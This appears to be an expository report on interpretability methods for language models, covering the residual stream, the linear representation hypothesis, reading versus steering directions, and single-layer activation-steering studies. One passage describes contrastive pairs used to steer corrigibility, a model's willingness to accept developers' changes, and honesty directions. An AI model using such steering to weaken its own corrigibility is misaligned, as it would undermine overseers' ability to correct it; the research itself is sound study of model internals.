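# Reading concepts inside language models: steering one direction at one layer and analysing structure across layers

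## How a language model's layers hold information

A language model is a neural network that takes in a stretch of text and computes a probability for every possible next piece of text. Between input and output, it computes a great many intermediate numbers. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what neural networks compute and how this produces their outputs, search those numbers for concepts that people recognise, such as sentiment, truth or an emotion. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that stays identifiable across contexts. They allow that a network may hold concepts that people have no word for. Sentiment, meaning whether a text is positive or negative about its subject, is a convenient example because it is easy to name and easy to vary on purpose.

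### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

The model first splits its input into tokens, which are whole words, fragments of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. It then looks up each token in a table to get a vector, an ordered list of numbers with a fixed length d. According to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), d is in the hundreds for small models and in the tens of thousands for large ones.

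Most current language models are transformers, which pass these vectors through a stack of layers. The layers share one design, but each has its own trained parameters. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 96 layers. Each layer contains an attention block and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block. The attention block moves information between tokens. For each token, it computes weights over that token and the ones before it, then takes a weighted sum of vectors derived from them. In "The film was not delightful", only attention can make the vector at "delightful" depend on the word "not". The MLP block processes each token separately. It multiplies the token's vector by a matrix to get a much longer list, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return it to length d.

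Neither block overwrites the vector it receives. Each adds its output to it, and the running total for a token is the residual stream. One layer's update is

h(l+1) = h(l) + F_l(h(l))

where h(l) holds the vectors that arrive at layer l, one per token, and F_l bundles everything the layer computes: F_l(h) = Attn(h) + MLP(h + Attn(h)). The vector for one token at one layer is an activation. The formula leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling step inside each layer. Barez and colleagues omit it too, on the ground that for a fixed input the step comes close to a simple rescaling, most of which the neighbouring matrices can absorb.

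Repeating the update from the first layer to the last gives a plain sum:

h(L) = h(0) + F_0(h(0)) + F_1(h(1)) + … + F_(L−1)(h(L−1))

A final matrix turns the last token's total into a score, or logit, for each vocabulary entry, and the softmax function converts these scores into probabilities.

Because the stream is a sum, whatever one layer adds remains available to all later layers until some layer adds its negative. Elhage and colleagues describe the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. They also point out that its coordinates have no special status, because rotating the whole stream and adjusting every matrix that touches it to match would leave the model's outputs exactly the same. So there is no particular reason to expect sentiment to be stored at, say, coordinate 1,207. This symmetry applies the same rotation to the entire model, so it doesn't determine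 whether a concept keeps its direction from one layer to the next, which has to be measured.

### Directions, projections and cosines

Even if individual coordinates have no special meaning, a concept may still correspond to a direction that combines several of them. According to the linear representation hypothesis, concepts generally do, and the distance along the direction gives the concept's strength. Two-dimensional vectors are enough to show the arithmetic.

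Suppose d = 2. At some layer, reviews that praise a film have mean activation (4, 3), and matched reviews that criticize it have mean activation (1, −1). The difference of means is (3, 4), which has length √(9 + 16) = 5. Dividing by 5 gives the unit vector u = (0.6, 0.8), a candidate concept direction for sentiment at this layer.

A new review produces the activation h = (3, 1). Multiplying the matching entries of u and h and adding the results gives the projection of h onto u, 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6. This number measures how far h extends along u. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) call it a token's "sentiment activation" in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*. The mean for praise projects to 4.8 and the mean for panning to −0.2, so the halfway mark is 2.3 and the new review falls just on the positive side. A probe, a simple classifier trained on activations,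 draws a boundary of this kind.

In the same example, steering with a coefficient of 2 adds 2u to h, which gives (4.2, 2.6) and raises the projection onto u from 2.6 to 4.6. Directional ablation subtracts 2.6u from h, which gives (1.44, −1.08). This reduces the projection onto u to zero and leaves the part of h perpendicular to u unchanged.

The cosine compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. For h and u it is the projection divided by the length of h, or 2.6/3.16 ≈ 0.82. For two unit vectors it is their dot product, so u and (1, 0) have a cosine of 0.6. How close a relation this indicates depends on the number of dimensions. In a plane, a cosine of 0.6 is an unremarkable angle of 53 degrees. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of around 0.016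 in size, so 0.6 indicates a close relation. The two directions are still far from identical, because only 36 per cent of one unit vector's squared length lies along the other.

### Four claims in the phrase "found a concept"

When a researcher reports having found sentiment in a model, what has the researcher shown? Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, argue that words such as "encodes" and "represents" blur questions that need different evidence. They sort the questions with the causal ladder of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which runs from association, through the effect of an intervention, to what would have happened in a particular case had something been different. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, use a finer scale of six levels, from the bare statistical presence of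 a feature to an account that predicts cases it was not fitted to. For work on directions and layers, four claims need separate names:

1. *Decodability*: a classifier of a stated kind can read the concept from activations at a given layer.
2. *Sufficiency*: changing the activation along a given direction is enough to change the model's behaviour in the expected way.
3. *Use*: on ordinary text, with nobody intervening, the model's output depends on the component along that direction.
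4. *Continuity*: the representation at one layer is the same one that researchers find at another.

A probe can decode a concept from a layer even when adding the probe's direction is not sufficient to produce that concept in the output. For example, if happy restaurant customers mostly write about food and unhappy ones about service, a sentiment probe may reach high accuracy by detecting the topic. Adding the "food" direction will not make a complaint friendlier. A probe can also succeed by memorising which words carry which label. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes the usual safeguard, a control task in which random labels replace the real ones.

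 If the probe does nearly as well on the random labels, its accuracy on sentiment says little about the model.

Even a sound probe can find information that no longer affects the model's output. After attention has copied a review's verdict to the last token, the activation at an earlier comma may still hold that verdict through the final layer, but editing it there changes nothing. An activation can also affect the output when a probe can't predict the outcome from it. At an early layer, the activation at "not" doesn't indicate whether the sentence will be positive or negative, but replacing it with the activation of "so" can reverse the outcome. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) makes both points about image models that count objects. Researchers therefore don't have to establish the four claims in order.

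It is harder to spot a direction that can change the output but that the model doesn't normally use, because the experiment appears to have worked. Suppose the later layers respond only to the first of two coordinates. Adding (2, 0), (2, 5) or (2, −3) then has exactly the same effect on the output. A researcher who tried only (2, 5) would report a working sentiment direction, although its cosine with the one that matters is 0.37. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) bases its argument on the fact that different vectors can have the same effect. A large added vector may also produce an activation that no real text produces, and so make the output cheerful through a mechanism the model doesn't use when it processes an actual review. Tigges and colleagues raise this concern about their own use of the technique.

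Researchers disagree about how much a successful intervention proves. The philosophy paper *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) adopts Jerry Fodor's condition that a genuine representation must have causal powers, and counts an expected change in output as strong evidence that the model itself uses what the probe found. Joshi and colleagues would conclude only that intervening at this place changes behaviour under the tested conditions. Their narrower conclusion is safer when the intervention adds a vector of arbitrary size. The philosophical argument is stronger when the edit substitutes a value that the model would have produced by itself, such as the sentiment component from a matched review of the opposite tone. If removing the component on ordinary reviews makes the model's verdicts worse, that is also some evidence that the model uses it. Neither test shows that the direction is the only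 one involved. Barez and colleagues warn that a direction that steers a behaviour may not capture all of how the model represents it.

A model can use directions at two different layers that a researcher could give the same label, even though they carry different information. For example, in the sentence "The film never fails to charm", a direction at layer 5 may track whether the current word is pleasant, which puts "fails" on the negative side, while a direction at layer 20 may track whether the writer liked the film. The model could use both, and a researcher could label both "sentiment".

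The same information can also change orientation. If we average the update formula over each set of reviews and subtract, the difference of means at the next layer equals the current difference plus the difference between the layer's average outputs. For example, if the current difference is (3, 4) and the layer contributes (2, −4), the next difference is (5, 0). The concept direction has rotated from (0.6, 0.8) to (1, 0), and the cosine between the two is 0.6. The old direction still separates the two sets, but by 3 units instead of 5. Even a high cosine would not show that later layers still use the information, since a component can stay in the stream because no layer has cancelled it, long after later layers have stopped depending on it. Anyone claiming continuity therefore has to specify whether the orientation stays the same, the information is still present, or the later representation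 derives from the earlier one.

### Two approaches, and the two contrasts they mix

One approach is to find a single direction at a single layer and intervene on it. Researchers write contrastive pairs, which are texts that differ only in the concept, and compute a direction from the model's activations on them. Tigges and colleagues, for example, filled a template for a short film review with either positive or negative adjectives and verbs, and took the activations at the adjective. They computed a direction at each layer by difference of means and by four other methods. To test it, they replaced the activation's component along the direction with the value from a review of the opposite sentiment, and measured how much this changed the difference between the logits of the right and wrong continuations. Such experiments most directly test whether changing the direction is sufficient to change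 the model's output and, with suitable controls, whether the model normally uses that direction.

Cross-layer structural analysis examines how activations at many layers relate. Henry (2026), in *The Concept Allocation Zone*, objects that choosing the "best layer" for a concept captures only one point in a process that extends across layers. Henry proposes measuring at every layer how well the activations separate texts with the concept from texts without it. Other methods compare entire layers, translate intermediate activations into likely output words, or learn a common set of features for several layers. Such methods can be used to study continuity across layers, which an experiment at one layer cannot show. But good separation at a layer is evidence only that the concept can be decoded from the activations there. Testing whether the model depends on that information requires an intervention.

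The two approaches differ in whether they study one layer or link many, and in whether they represent a concept as one direction or allow it a richer geometry, such as a plane, a curve or a set of several directions. Either can vary without the other. For example, Du, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, study richer geometry but analyse each layer separately. They describe the same event positively and negatively in a fixed tone or for a fixed audience, and take the difference Δ between the two activations. They then remove its component along a shared sentiment direction B, leaving Δ − (Δ·B)B, and look for structure in the remainder.

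| | One direction | Richer geometry |
|---|---|---|
| One layer at a time | Replace or add a sentiment component at one layer (Tigges and colleagues) | Analyse what remains after removing the shared sentiment direction (Du and colleagues) |
| Many layers linked | Follow a concept's separating direction through depth (Henry) | Compare whole activation spaces, or learn features that span several layers |

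Researchers can misdiagnose a failed intervention if they confuse the number of directions with the number of layers. Suppose that removing a sentiment direction at layer 12 doesn't change how a model classifies reviews. Sentiment may occupy several dimensions at that layer, and the researcher removed only one. Or the direction may have captured all the sentiment information at layer 12, but later layers reconstructed the classification from other tokens. Removing more directions at layer 12 tests the first explanation, while removing one direction at each of several layers tests the second.

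## What the linear account predicts within and between layers

The linear representation hypothesis concerns the activations at a single layer, so it doesn't predict how a concept's direction at layer 5 relates to its direction at layer 20. Predictions about how layers relate come from the transformer's update rule, h(l+1) = h(l) + F_l(h(l)), and they hold whether or not the hypothesis is true.

### The hypothesis at one layer

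Chris Olah, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, gives the hypothesis two conditions in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). Composition as addition means that a model represents a feature, roughly a concept in this report's sense, by adding a vector for it, so a text with two features gets the sum of two vectors. Intensity as scaling means that the added vector grows longer as the feature gets stronger, or as the model becomes more confident of it. Together they give

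h = b + x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + …

where b is a baseline, w_i the direction for feature i, and x_i its strength in this text. If the formula holds, turning a complaint into praise changes the activation by the same vector in a formal letter as in a casual message.

Features can add and scale without being one-dimensional. Olah concedes that an earlier definition from his team did not separate these two properties. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) gives the standard example, in which models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which takes two dimensions. The angle can then represent the day and the distance from the centre its intensity, and the whole vector can still add to the rest of the activation. Olah considers addition and scaling much more fundamental than one-dimensionality. He argues that interpretability methods could adapt to features with several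 dimensions, but that if features didn't add and scale, researchers would have to rethink even how to read a model's weights.

The hypothesis also has a strong form, that every feature has a linear representation, and a weak form, that some do. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) takes this distinction from Smith's essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*. Finding one successful sentiment direction supports only the weak form. If one feature clearly lacks a linear representation, the strong form is false, but the weak form can still be true. Most experiments on single directions therefore test a narrower claim, that a particular concept is linear at a particular layer on a particular kind of text.

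### Separate directions for reading and steering

The direction that adds a concept is generally the wrong direction for measuring it. If, at some layer, each unit of positive sentiment adds (1, −1) and each unit of formality adds (0, 1), then a review with sentiment 2 and formality 1 has the activation 2 × (1, −1) + (0, 1) = (2, −1). The dot product with (1, 0) ignores formality and gives the sentiment, 2. The dot product with (1, 1) ignores sentiment and gives the formality, 1. Measuring sentiment with the steering direction, (1, −1), gives 3 for this review but 4 for a review with the same sentiment and formality 0. Steering with the direction that measures sentiment is also a mistake, because adding (1, 0) raises both sentiment and formality by 1.

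In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) turn this relation into theorems about the model's last step. Let λ be the final vector from which the model predicts the next token, and γ(y) be token y's vector in the output matrix. The probability of y is proportional to exp(λ·γ(y)), so the log odds of "queen" against "king" are λ·(γ(queen) − γ(king)). Park and colleagues define a concept by word pairs that differ only in that concept. The concept has a linear representation if the differences for all its pairs point in the same direction, r. The log odds for every pair are then a positive multiple of λ·r, so r is a reading direction that needs no training. Unlike a trained probe, r doesn't include correlated concepts, because the word pairs hold them fixed.

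A steering direction s for the same concept must have a positive dot product with r, so that adding s raises the concept. It must also have a dot product of zero with the reading direction of every *causally separable* concept, meaning one that can vary independently. Gender and the choice between English and French are separable, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" all exist. Adding cs to λ then shifts the log odds for the target concept in proportion to c and leaves those for the separable concepts unchanged.

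To get from a reading direction r to a steering direction s, Park and colleagues need to define which directions are perpendicular, because training doesn't determine this. For any invertible matrix A, we can replace every γ by Aγ and every λ by (Aᵀ)⁻¹λ without changing the dot products λ·γ or the model's probabilities, but the angles between the γ vectors can change. Park and colleagues therefore choose an inner product, aᵀMb, that makes the reading directions of separable concepts perpendicular. They call it the *causal inner product* and prove that s = Mr, up to scale. In the sentiment example, the matrix M = [[1, −1], [−1, 2]] turns the reading direction (1, 0) into the steering direction (1, −1), and (1, 1) into (0, 1).

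In practice, Park and colleagues set M to the inverse covariance matrix of the γ vectors over the whole vocabulary. This assumes that a randomly drawn word's value on one concept doesn't help to predict its value on a separable one. Even with this assumption, the conditions leave d free parameters, and they say they have no principle for choosing among the possibilities.

They tested the theory on the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2, with 27 concepts. For 26 of them, the word pairs lined up with the concept's direction much better than random pairs did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its part. A French-to-Spanish direction built only from word pairs also separated passages of French Wikipedia from Spanish ones, which is a real test because the passages weren't used to build the direction. The steering result is less informative. After "Long live the", adding the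 male-to-female vector with a coefficient of 0.2 made "queen" the most likely next word instead of "king". But the logits are just λ multiplied by one matrix, so this rise follows by arithmetic once the pair lines up with r.

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* disputes the evidence on perpendicularity, reporting that the pattern appears practically everywhere, including where it should not. In thousands of dimensions, most pairs of vectors are nearly perpendicular anyway, and multiplying by an inverse covariance can produce more such pairs. This objection weakens the claim that the causal inner product captures meaning, but it does not affect the algebra linking r and s. Park and colleagues state that they do not address the activations of intermediate layers, where most steering takes place.

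The distinction between the two kinds of vector does carry over to those layers. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) shows that a change of coordinates h → Ah turns a steering vector v into Av, but a probe's weights w into (Aᵀ)⁻¹w. This change preserves the dot product w·v but generally not the cosine between w and v. In the sentiment example, the reading and steering directions are perfect counterparts, but their cosine is only 0.71. A modest cosine between a probe and a difference of means is therefore poor evidence that they correspond to different concepts.

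### How an added vector reaches later layers

Suppose a researcher adds a small vector v at layer l. The layer now receives h + v and passes on h + v + F_l(h + v). To first order, F_l(h + v) = F_l(h) + J_l v, where J_l = ∂F_l/∂h is the layer's Jacobian, the matrix of rates at which each output coordinate responds to each input coordinate. The change that arrives at layer l+1 is therefore (I + J_l)v, where I is the identity matrix. Each further layer multiplies by a matrix of its own, so that at layer m the change is approximately

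(I + J_(m−1)) … (I + J_(l+1)) (I + J_l) v

For two layers, multiplying out gives v + J_l v + J_(l+1) v + J_(l+1) J_l v. The first term is the original vector, which the skip connection (the part of the update that copies h unchanged) carries forward. The other terms are what the layers add in response to it.

Take v = (1, 0) and a layer that responds to the first coordinate by writing half of it into the second. Then

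I + J = [[1, 0], [0.5, 1]]

and v arrives as (1, 0.5). Its cosine with the original is 1/√1.25 ≈ 0.89. After a second layer of the same kind the vector is (1, 1), with a cosine of 0.71. All of the original vector is still present after both layers. A layer with J = [[−1, 0], [0, 0]] would remove it.

In a full model, h contains one vector for each token, and J_l contains a block for each pair of tokens. Attention produces the blocks that link an earlier token to a later one. A vector added at the word "delightful" can therefore change the activation at the full stop, and a researcher who measures only at "delightful" will miss that part of the effect.

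The formula is reliable only for small additions, because the error grows with the square of the coefficient. Suppose a layer writes into the second coordinate the amount by which the first exceeds 3, and nothing if it doesn't. If the first coordinate is 1, the Jacobian is zero, so the formula predicts no response at any coefficient. This is correct for adding (1, 0), but adding (4, 0) raises the first coordinate to 5, and the layer writes 2. Intensity as scaling can fail when layers behave this way, and Hewitt trained a single vector that steers a model towards four different tasks at four different coefficients.

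Any smooth network has Jacobians, so the product formula is not evidence for the linear representation hypothesis. The Jacobians also depend on the text, because attention weights and MLP responses vary with the input. A fixed sentiment vector can work on both restaurant reviews and political speeches only if the product maps it to vectors with a similar effect in both. A steering experiment on varied prompts can test for this regularity across texts. The regularity also matters for the Jacobian lens, which uses such matrices to translate an intermediate activation into output words.

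### Why behaviour cannot single out one steering vector

If we continue the product through the final matrix to the logits, we get one matrix J, and the first-order effect of v on the logits is Jv. If Jn = 0 for some nonzero vector n, then J(v + cn) = Jv for every number c, so adding any multiple of n to v leaves its first-order effect unchanged.

If the log odds of a positive word are twice the second coordinate of the output of the layer described above, then adding (a, b) to the layer's input changes the log odds by a + 2b. Adding v = (1, 0) therefore raises them by 1. Adding (2, −1) has no effect, so subtracting it from v gives a vector, (−1, 1), that also raises the log odds by 1. The cosine between v and (−1, 1) is −0.71, so the two vectors point largely in opposite directions.

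*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* builds a general proof on this argument. How far the proof applies to a given model depends on how many vectors have no effect on the output, which is harder to establish. A model with 4,096 dimensions per activation and a vocabulary many times larger has enough outputs for every direction to affect at least one of them, so there may be no vector with exactly zero effect. Which vectors have no effect also depends on the prompt. In a two-dimensional example, if one prompt's output responds only to the first coordinate and another's only to the second, each prompt has vectors that don't affect its output, but no nonzero vector leaves both outputs unchanged. Two steering vectors are interchangeable in general only if every relevant prompt's Jacobian sends their difference to zero.

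The paper's measurements do not settle this. The paper estimates the number of inactive dimensions from how activations vary over 200 prompts, and finds an effective rank of about 60 out of 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B. But adding a vector along a direction in which activations seldom vary may still have a large effect, and the paper acknowledges that it did not check its estimate against the Jacobian. If each prompt contributed one activation, the measured rank could not have exceeded 199.

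Its behavioural tests used steering vectors for five traits, including sentiment and formality, in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. Adding a random unit vector perpendicular to the steering vector made little difference to classifier scores of the generated text. The average change was 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen, and the paper counts anything under 0.2 as negligible. But when the perpendicular vector was as long as the steering vector, it moved the logits 54 to 105 per cent as much as the steering vector did. These additions therefore changed the output considerably, in ways that a sentiment or formality classifier doesn't pick up.

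In another test, the paper compared the difference of means for sentiment in Llama with the direction along which the activations varied most. The cosine between the two was −0.54, yet the classifier scores differed by only 0.19 standard deviations. This similarity is striking only if both vectors moved sentiment strongly, since two vectors with little effect would also produce similar scores. The evidence supports the limited conclusion that scores for one trait cannot identify a unique vector. Tests that also measure unrelated changes in the output can rule out many of the alternative vectors.

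### What a difference of means does between layers

For a difference of means, an exact relation replaces the first-order one. With Δ(l) for the difference of means at layer l and D(l) for the corresponding difference in the layer's average output, the averaged update rule is

Δ(l+1) = Δ(l) + D(l)

The relation holds without assuming linearity or small changes. Over many layers, Δ(m) is Δ(l) plus the sum of the D terms in between.

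Suppose the difference at layer l is Δ(l) = (1, 0) and the layer adds D(l) = (0, 2). The next difference is (1, 2), whose cosine with the old one is 1/√5 ≈ 0.45. By this report's definition the concept direction has rotated by 63 degrees, even though the layer left the old component at length 1 and only added a larger one perpendicular to it. A layer that adds (−0.5, 1) instead produces (0.5, 1), which has the same cosine with (1, 0), but it removes half of the old component. To tell the two cases apart, a researcher has to report the length of Δ(l+1) along the old direction as well as the cosine. Even if the old component is intact, an old probe may work less well than before, because the layer may also have increased the spread among texts of the same kind.

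A layer can also turn existing content, despite the skip connection. With J = [[0, −0.5], [0.5, 0]], the matrix I + J sends (1, 0) to (1, 0.5) and (0, 1) to (−0.5, 1), so both vectors turn by 27 degrees. The layer in the earlier example also sent (1, 0) to (1, 0.5) but left (0, 1) unchanged. The cosine between (1, 0) and its output is 0.89 for both layers, so distinguishing a turn of the whole space from an addition to one concept requires tracking several directions.

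Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, looked for this difference in 12-layer models he had trained himself, with about 125 million parameters. Over the last few layers, where the predicted token emerges, the best-fitting rotation explained only 38 per cent of the change. The activations also grew 1.74 times longer, and rotation cannot change length. In the earlier layers, a single rotation per layer, fitted to the activations in general, accurately predicted how a whole set of concepts moved (R² = 0.93). Both processes seem to occur, at least in models of this size.

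The exact relation also shows why the difference of means at a later layer need not be the earlier one carried forward. Suppose the two examples that start from (1, 0) describe the same layer. If a researcher adds (1, 0) while the model processes a neutral text, the next layer changes by (1, 0.5). On natural texts, the difference at the next layer is (1, 2). The remaining (0, 1.5) must have another source, such as information that attention brought in from other words, or a response too nonlinear for the Jacobian to capture. Steering at layer l with Δ(l) and steering at layer l+1 with Δ(l+1) are then different interventions, even though both vectors are the difference of means for the same concept.

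### Why cosines between layers are meaningful

All these comparisons assume that layers l and l+1 use the same coordinates. A researcher can rotate the whole residual stream without changing the output, but if they could do the same to each layer separately, a cosine between layers would be meaningless.

*SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) proves the result for the whole stream in models that use RMSNorm, which rescales each activation to a standard length. Let Q be an orthogonal matrix (a rotation or reflection). Q preserves lengths, so applying it before or after normalising gives the same result. Each block's input matrices can undo Q and its output matrices can reapply it, so the block writes QF(h) instead of F(h). The update becomes Qh + QF(h) = Q(h + F(h)), and the final matrix undoes Q before computing the logits. Directions a and b at two layers become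 Qa and Qb, and their cosine stays the same.

If each layer had its own matrix, the stream at layer l would be Q_l h, and at the next layer it would have to be Q_(l+1)(h + F(h)). The block's output matrices can be adjusted to produce Q_(l+1)F(h), but the skip connection carries Q_l h forward unchanged, where Q_(l+1)h is needed. These two are equal for all h only if Q_l = Q_(l+1). Ashkboos and colleagues wanted separate rotations because they compress a model by aligning each block's input with its main directions of variation and deleting the minor ones. They therefore had to insert an extra matrix, equivalent to Q_(l+1)Q_lᵀ, into every skip connection. A standard transformer has no such matrix, so its layers share one basis, and a cosine of 0.45 between two layers does not depend on an arbitrary choice of basis at each.

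Some models, such as GPT-2, use LayerNorm, which also subtracts the average of an activation's coordinates. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this singles out one direction, the vector whose entries are all 1. Every block and the final step discard the component along this direction, so a researcher can add any multiple of it to a steering vector without changing the output. The steering vector is therefore not unique, and this holds exactly for every prompt and coefficient. The discarded component can also distort cosines, so in these models it is safer to subtract each vector's average before computing them.

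Training may still favour particular coordinates. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) reports that individual coordinates in trained models are less interchangeable than the theory suggests. It provisionally attributes this to Adam, a common training algorithm that scales its updates separately for each coordinate. This affects which coordinates carry the information, but the rotated model would still compute the same function.

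Yao and colleagues criticise the habit of carrying a direction from one layer to another unchanged merely because both activations have d entries. They are right that equal length does not justify this. An attention block, for example, uses queries and keys only through their dot products. Any invertible linear change to the queries, with a compensating change to the keys, leaves the output the same, so the angles among the keys alone are arbitrary. Comparing directions across layers is better justified in the residual stream, because the skip connection carries every vector forward unchanged and each layer adds to it. Later layers may still respond differently to the same direction.

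Only layers of the same model share a basis. Oskin used output matrices to align two of his models, which had been trained from different random starting points. After alignment, the frames containing their concepts were about 90 degrees apart, no closer than unrelated frames. A cosine between concept directions from two separately trained models therefore means little without a fitted map between their activations.

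## Experiments that add or remove one direction at one layer

Experiments that add or remove a direction follow roughly the same steps. The researcher gets a direction from the model's activations on contrastive pairs at a chosen token position, then chooses a layer and a coefficient. After intervening, the researcher scores both the target behaviour and everything that should have stayed the same. Studies differ at nearly every step, and these differences affect what their results mean.

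### From texts to a direction

Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, built each contrastive pair from a question with two possible answers, A and B. One copy of the question ends with "A" and the other with "B". One question asks the model to consent to a change in how formally it speaks. The copy ending with the letter for "yes" is the positive text for corrigibility, a willingness to accept changes from developers.

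The two copies differ in a single token, the answer letter A or B. If "A" were the corrigible answer to every question, the direction would also include the difference between the letters, so each letter needs to be the corrigible answer equally often. When Panickssery and colleagues plotted the activations, they could always separate them by letter, but they could separate them by behaviour only from about a third of the way through the layers.

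The researcher must also choose the token at which to read the activations. Panickssery and colleagues read them at the answer letter. In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) put each text into a template to ask the model how much of the concept the text contains. By default, they read the activations at the last token, just before the model would answer.

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) used activation patching to choose which token position to study. They asked LLaMA-2-13B to label the statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada" as true or false. Then they replaced one activation at a time with the corresponding activation from a copy of the prompt that had "Toronto" in place of "Chicago". Replacements changed the answer most at the city's name, at the end of the statement, and at the last token of the prompt. The activation at the last token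 already translates directly into words such as "true", so they looked for a representation of truth at the end of the statement, where the model has read all of it but has not yet produced an answer.

Suppose that, at the chosen position, texts with the concept have mean activation (3, 1, 1) and texts without it have mean activation (1, 1, 0). The difference of means is v = (2, 0, 1), which has length √5 ≈ 2.24, so the unit vector is u ≈ (0.89, 0, 0.45). The tutorial *Steering large language models* explains why subtraction works if each activation is the sum of a concept part and a remainder. The remainder's average cancels if it is the same in both groups, even if it is large. For concepts with no obvious opposite, *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (2023) subtracts the mean activation over a sample of general training text. The result includes anything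 else that distinguishes the target texts from ordinary ones.

Zou and colleagues usually take the first principal component of the differences between paired activations, the direction along which those differences vary most. Principal component analysis begins by subtracting the average, so if every pair differed by exactly (2, 0, 1), nothing would be left to analyse. For behaviours such as honesty, Zou and colleagues avoid this by reversing the sign of every second difference. The differences are then (2, 0, 1) and (−2, 0, −1) in equal numbers, and the first component is u. The method can run without labels, but it finds whatever varies most between the paired texts, which may be their topic. It also doesn't determine which end of the direction is positive, so Zou and colleagues used a few labelled examples to choose the sign and the layer.

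A probe trained by logistic regression can give a different direction on the same activations. Marks and Tegmark attribute this to features that vary independently of the concept but are not perpendicular to it. Suppose the third coordinate in the example also depends on text length, so that within each group it has variance 4, while the other two have variance 1 and all three vary independently. The third coordinate then predicts the concept less reliably. Marks and Tegmark prove that logistic regression finds the direction Σ⁻¹v, here (2, 0, 0.25), if data is unlimited and both groups have the same covariance matrix Σ. This direction classifies texts better than v, but it does not match the difference between the groups.

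A researcher can also train the vector by gradient descent, so that adding it makes the model assign a higher probability to example responses that contain the concept. Hewitt reports that trained vectors steer better than differences of means and degrade the text less, citing his own comparison, *Distinguishing Forms from Estimators*, among others. Because training selects the vector for its effect on the output, the vector need not resemble anything that happens inside the model when it reads ordinary text. Hewitt doesn't accept this as a reason to prefer differences of means, because he considers them unnatural too.

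### Adding, removing and choosing how much

For a new text with activation h = (2, 1, 0), adding twice the unit vector u gives h + 2u ≈ (3.79, 1, 0.89). Zou and colleagues write directional ablation as h − (h·v/‖v‖²)v. Here h·v = 4 and ‖v‖² = 5, so the result is h − 0.8v = (0.4, 1, −0.8), whose projection onto u is zero.

Ablation sets the projection to zero, which may not be its typical value in texts without the concept. In this example, the mean projection is 0.89 for texts without the concept and 3.13 for texts with it, so ablation moves h past the average for texts without it. Setting the projection to 0.89 instead would give h the typical value for those texts and produce (1.2, 1, −0.4). If a model behaves strangely after ablation, the unusual projection may be the reason.

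Coefficients from different papers are not comparable. In the example, a coefficient of 2 adds a vector of length 2. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) multiply the raw difference, so a coefficient of 2 would add (4, 0, 2), which is more than twice as long. Panickssery and colleagues first rescale their vectors to a common size across behaviours.

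Researchers usually choose a layer by trying them all. Panickssery and colleagues added and subtracted each vector once at every layer. The largest effects came at layer 13 and its neighbours in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat, and usually at layer 14 or 15 in the 13-billion-parameter version. They note that they used the same multiplier at every layer even though activations grow longer from layer to layer, so another multiplier might have favoured another layer.

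The experiments also differ in where they add the vector. Turner and colleagues add it at the start of the prompt. Panickssery and colleagues add it at every token after the prompt, and they suspect that this limits how strongly they can steer before the text deteriorates.

A multiple-choice question can be scored directly, using the probability of the answer that matches the behaviour. Free text has to be scored by a classifier or another language model, but it also shows the damage done by a large coefficient. In *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, Im and Li (2025) say that the field lacks consistent evaluation, and they test methods on both kinds of task.

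### The founding studies

Turner and colleagues built a steering vector from only two prompts. To make GPT-2-XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, write about weddings, they subtracted its activations on an empty prompt from those on the word "weddings". Adding the vector at layer 6 raised the share of continuations containing a wedding-related word from about 2 per cent to more than 90 per cent. The effect declined when they added the vector at later layers instead.

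To test whether the vector just acted as a hidden prompt, Turner and colleagues compared it with putting the word "weddings" in front of each sentence. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. On wedding-related sentences, perplexity fell to 0.875 of its normal value with the vector and 0.890 with the word. On unrelated sentences, the word raised perplexity to 1.132 times normal while the vector left it at 0.994, so the vector was more selective than this simple prompt.

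Turner and colleagues also took the difference between "Anger" and "Calm" before any layer had processed the words, and added it at layer 20. This barely made the text angrier, whereas adding the difference taken at layer 20 itself did make it angrier. They conclude that the vector's effect comes mostly from processing in the earlier layers. But they note that activations are much shorter at the start of the network, which may explain part of the gap between the two results.

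Effects on larger models were smaller. Turner and colleagues used a "Love" minus "Hate" vector to make LLaMA-3-8B continue film reviews with the opposite sentiment. Steering raised the success rate from 42 to 67 per cent on negative reviews and from 14 to 27 per cent on positive ones. It also made the text less fluent, and perplexity under a separate model rose from 6.1 to 15.2 on the negative reviews. A "Love" vector without "Hate" failed in the example they give, and they say they tried various pairs before finding their showcase examples.

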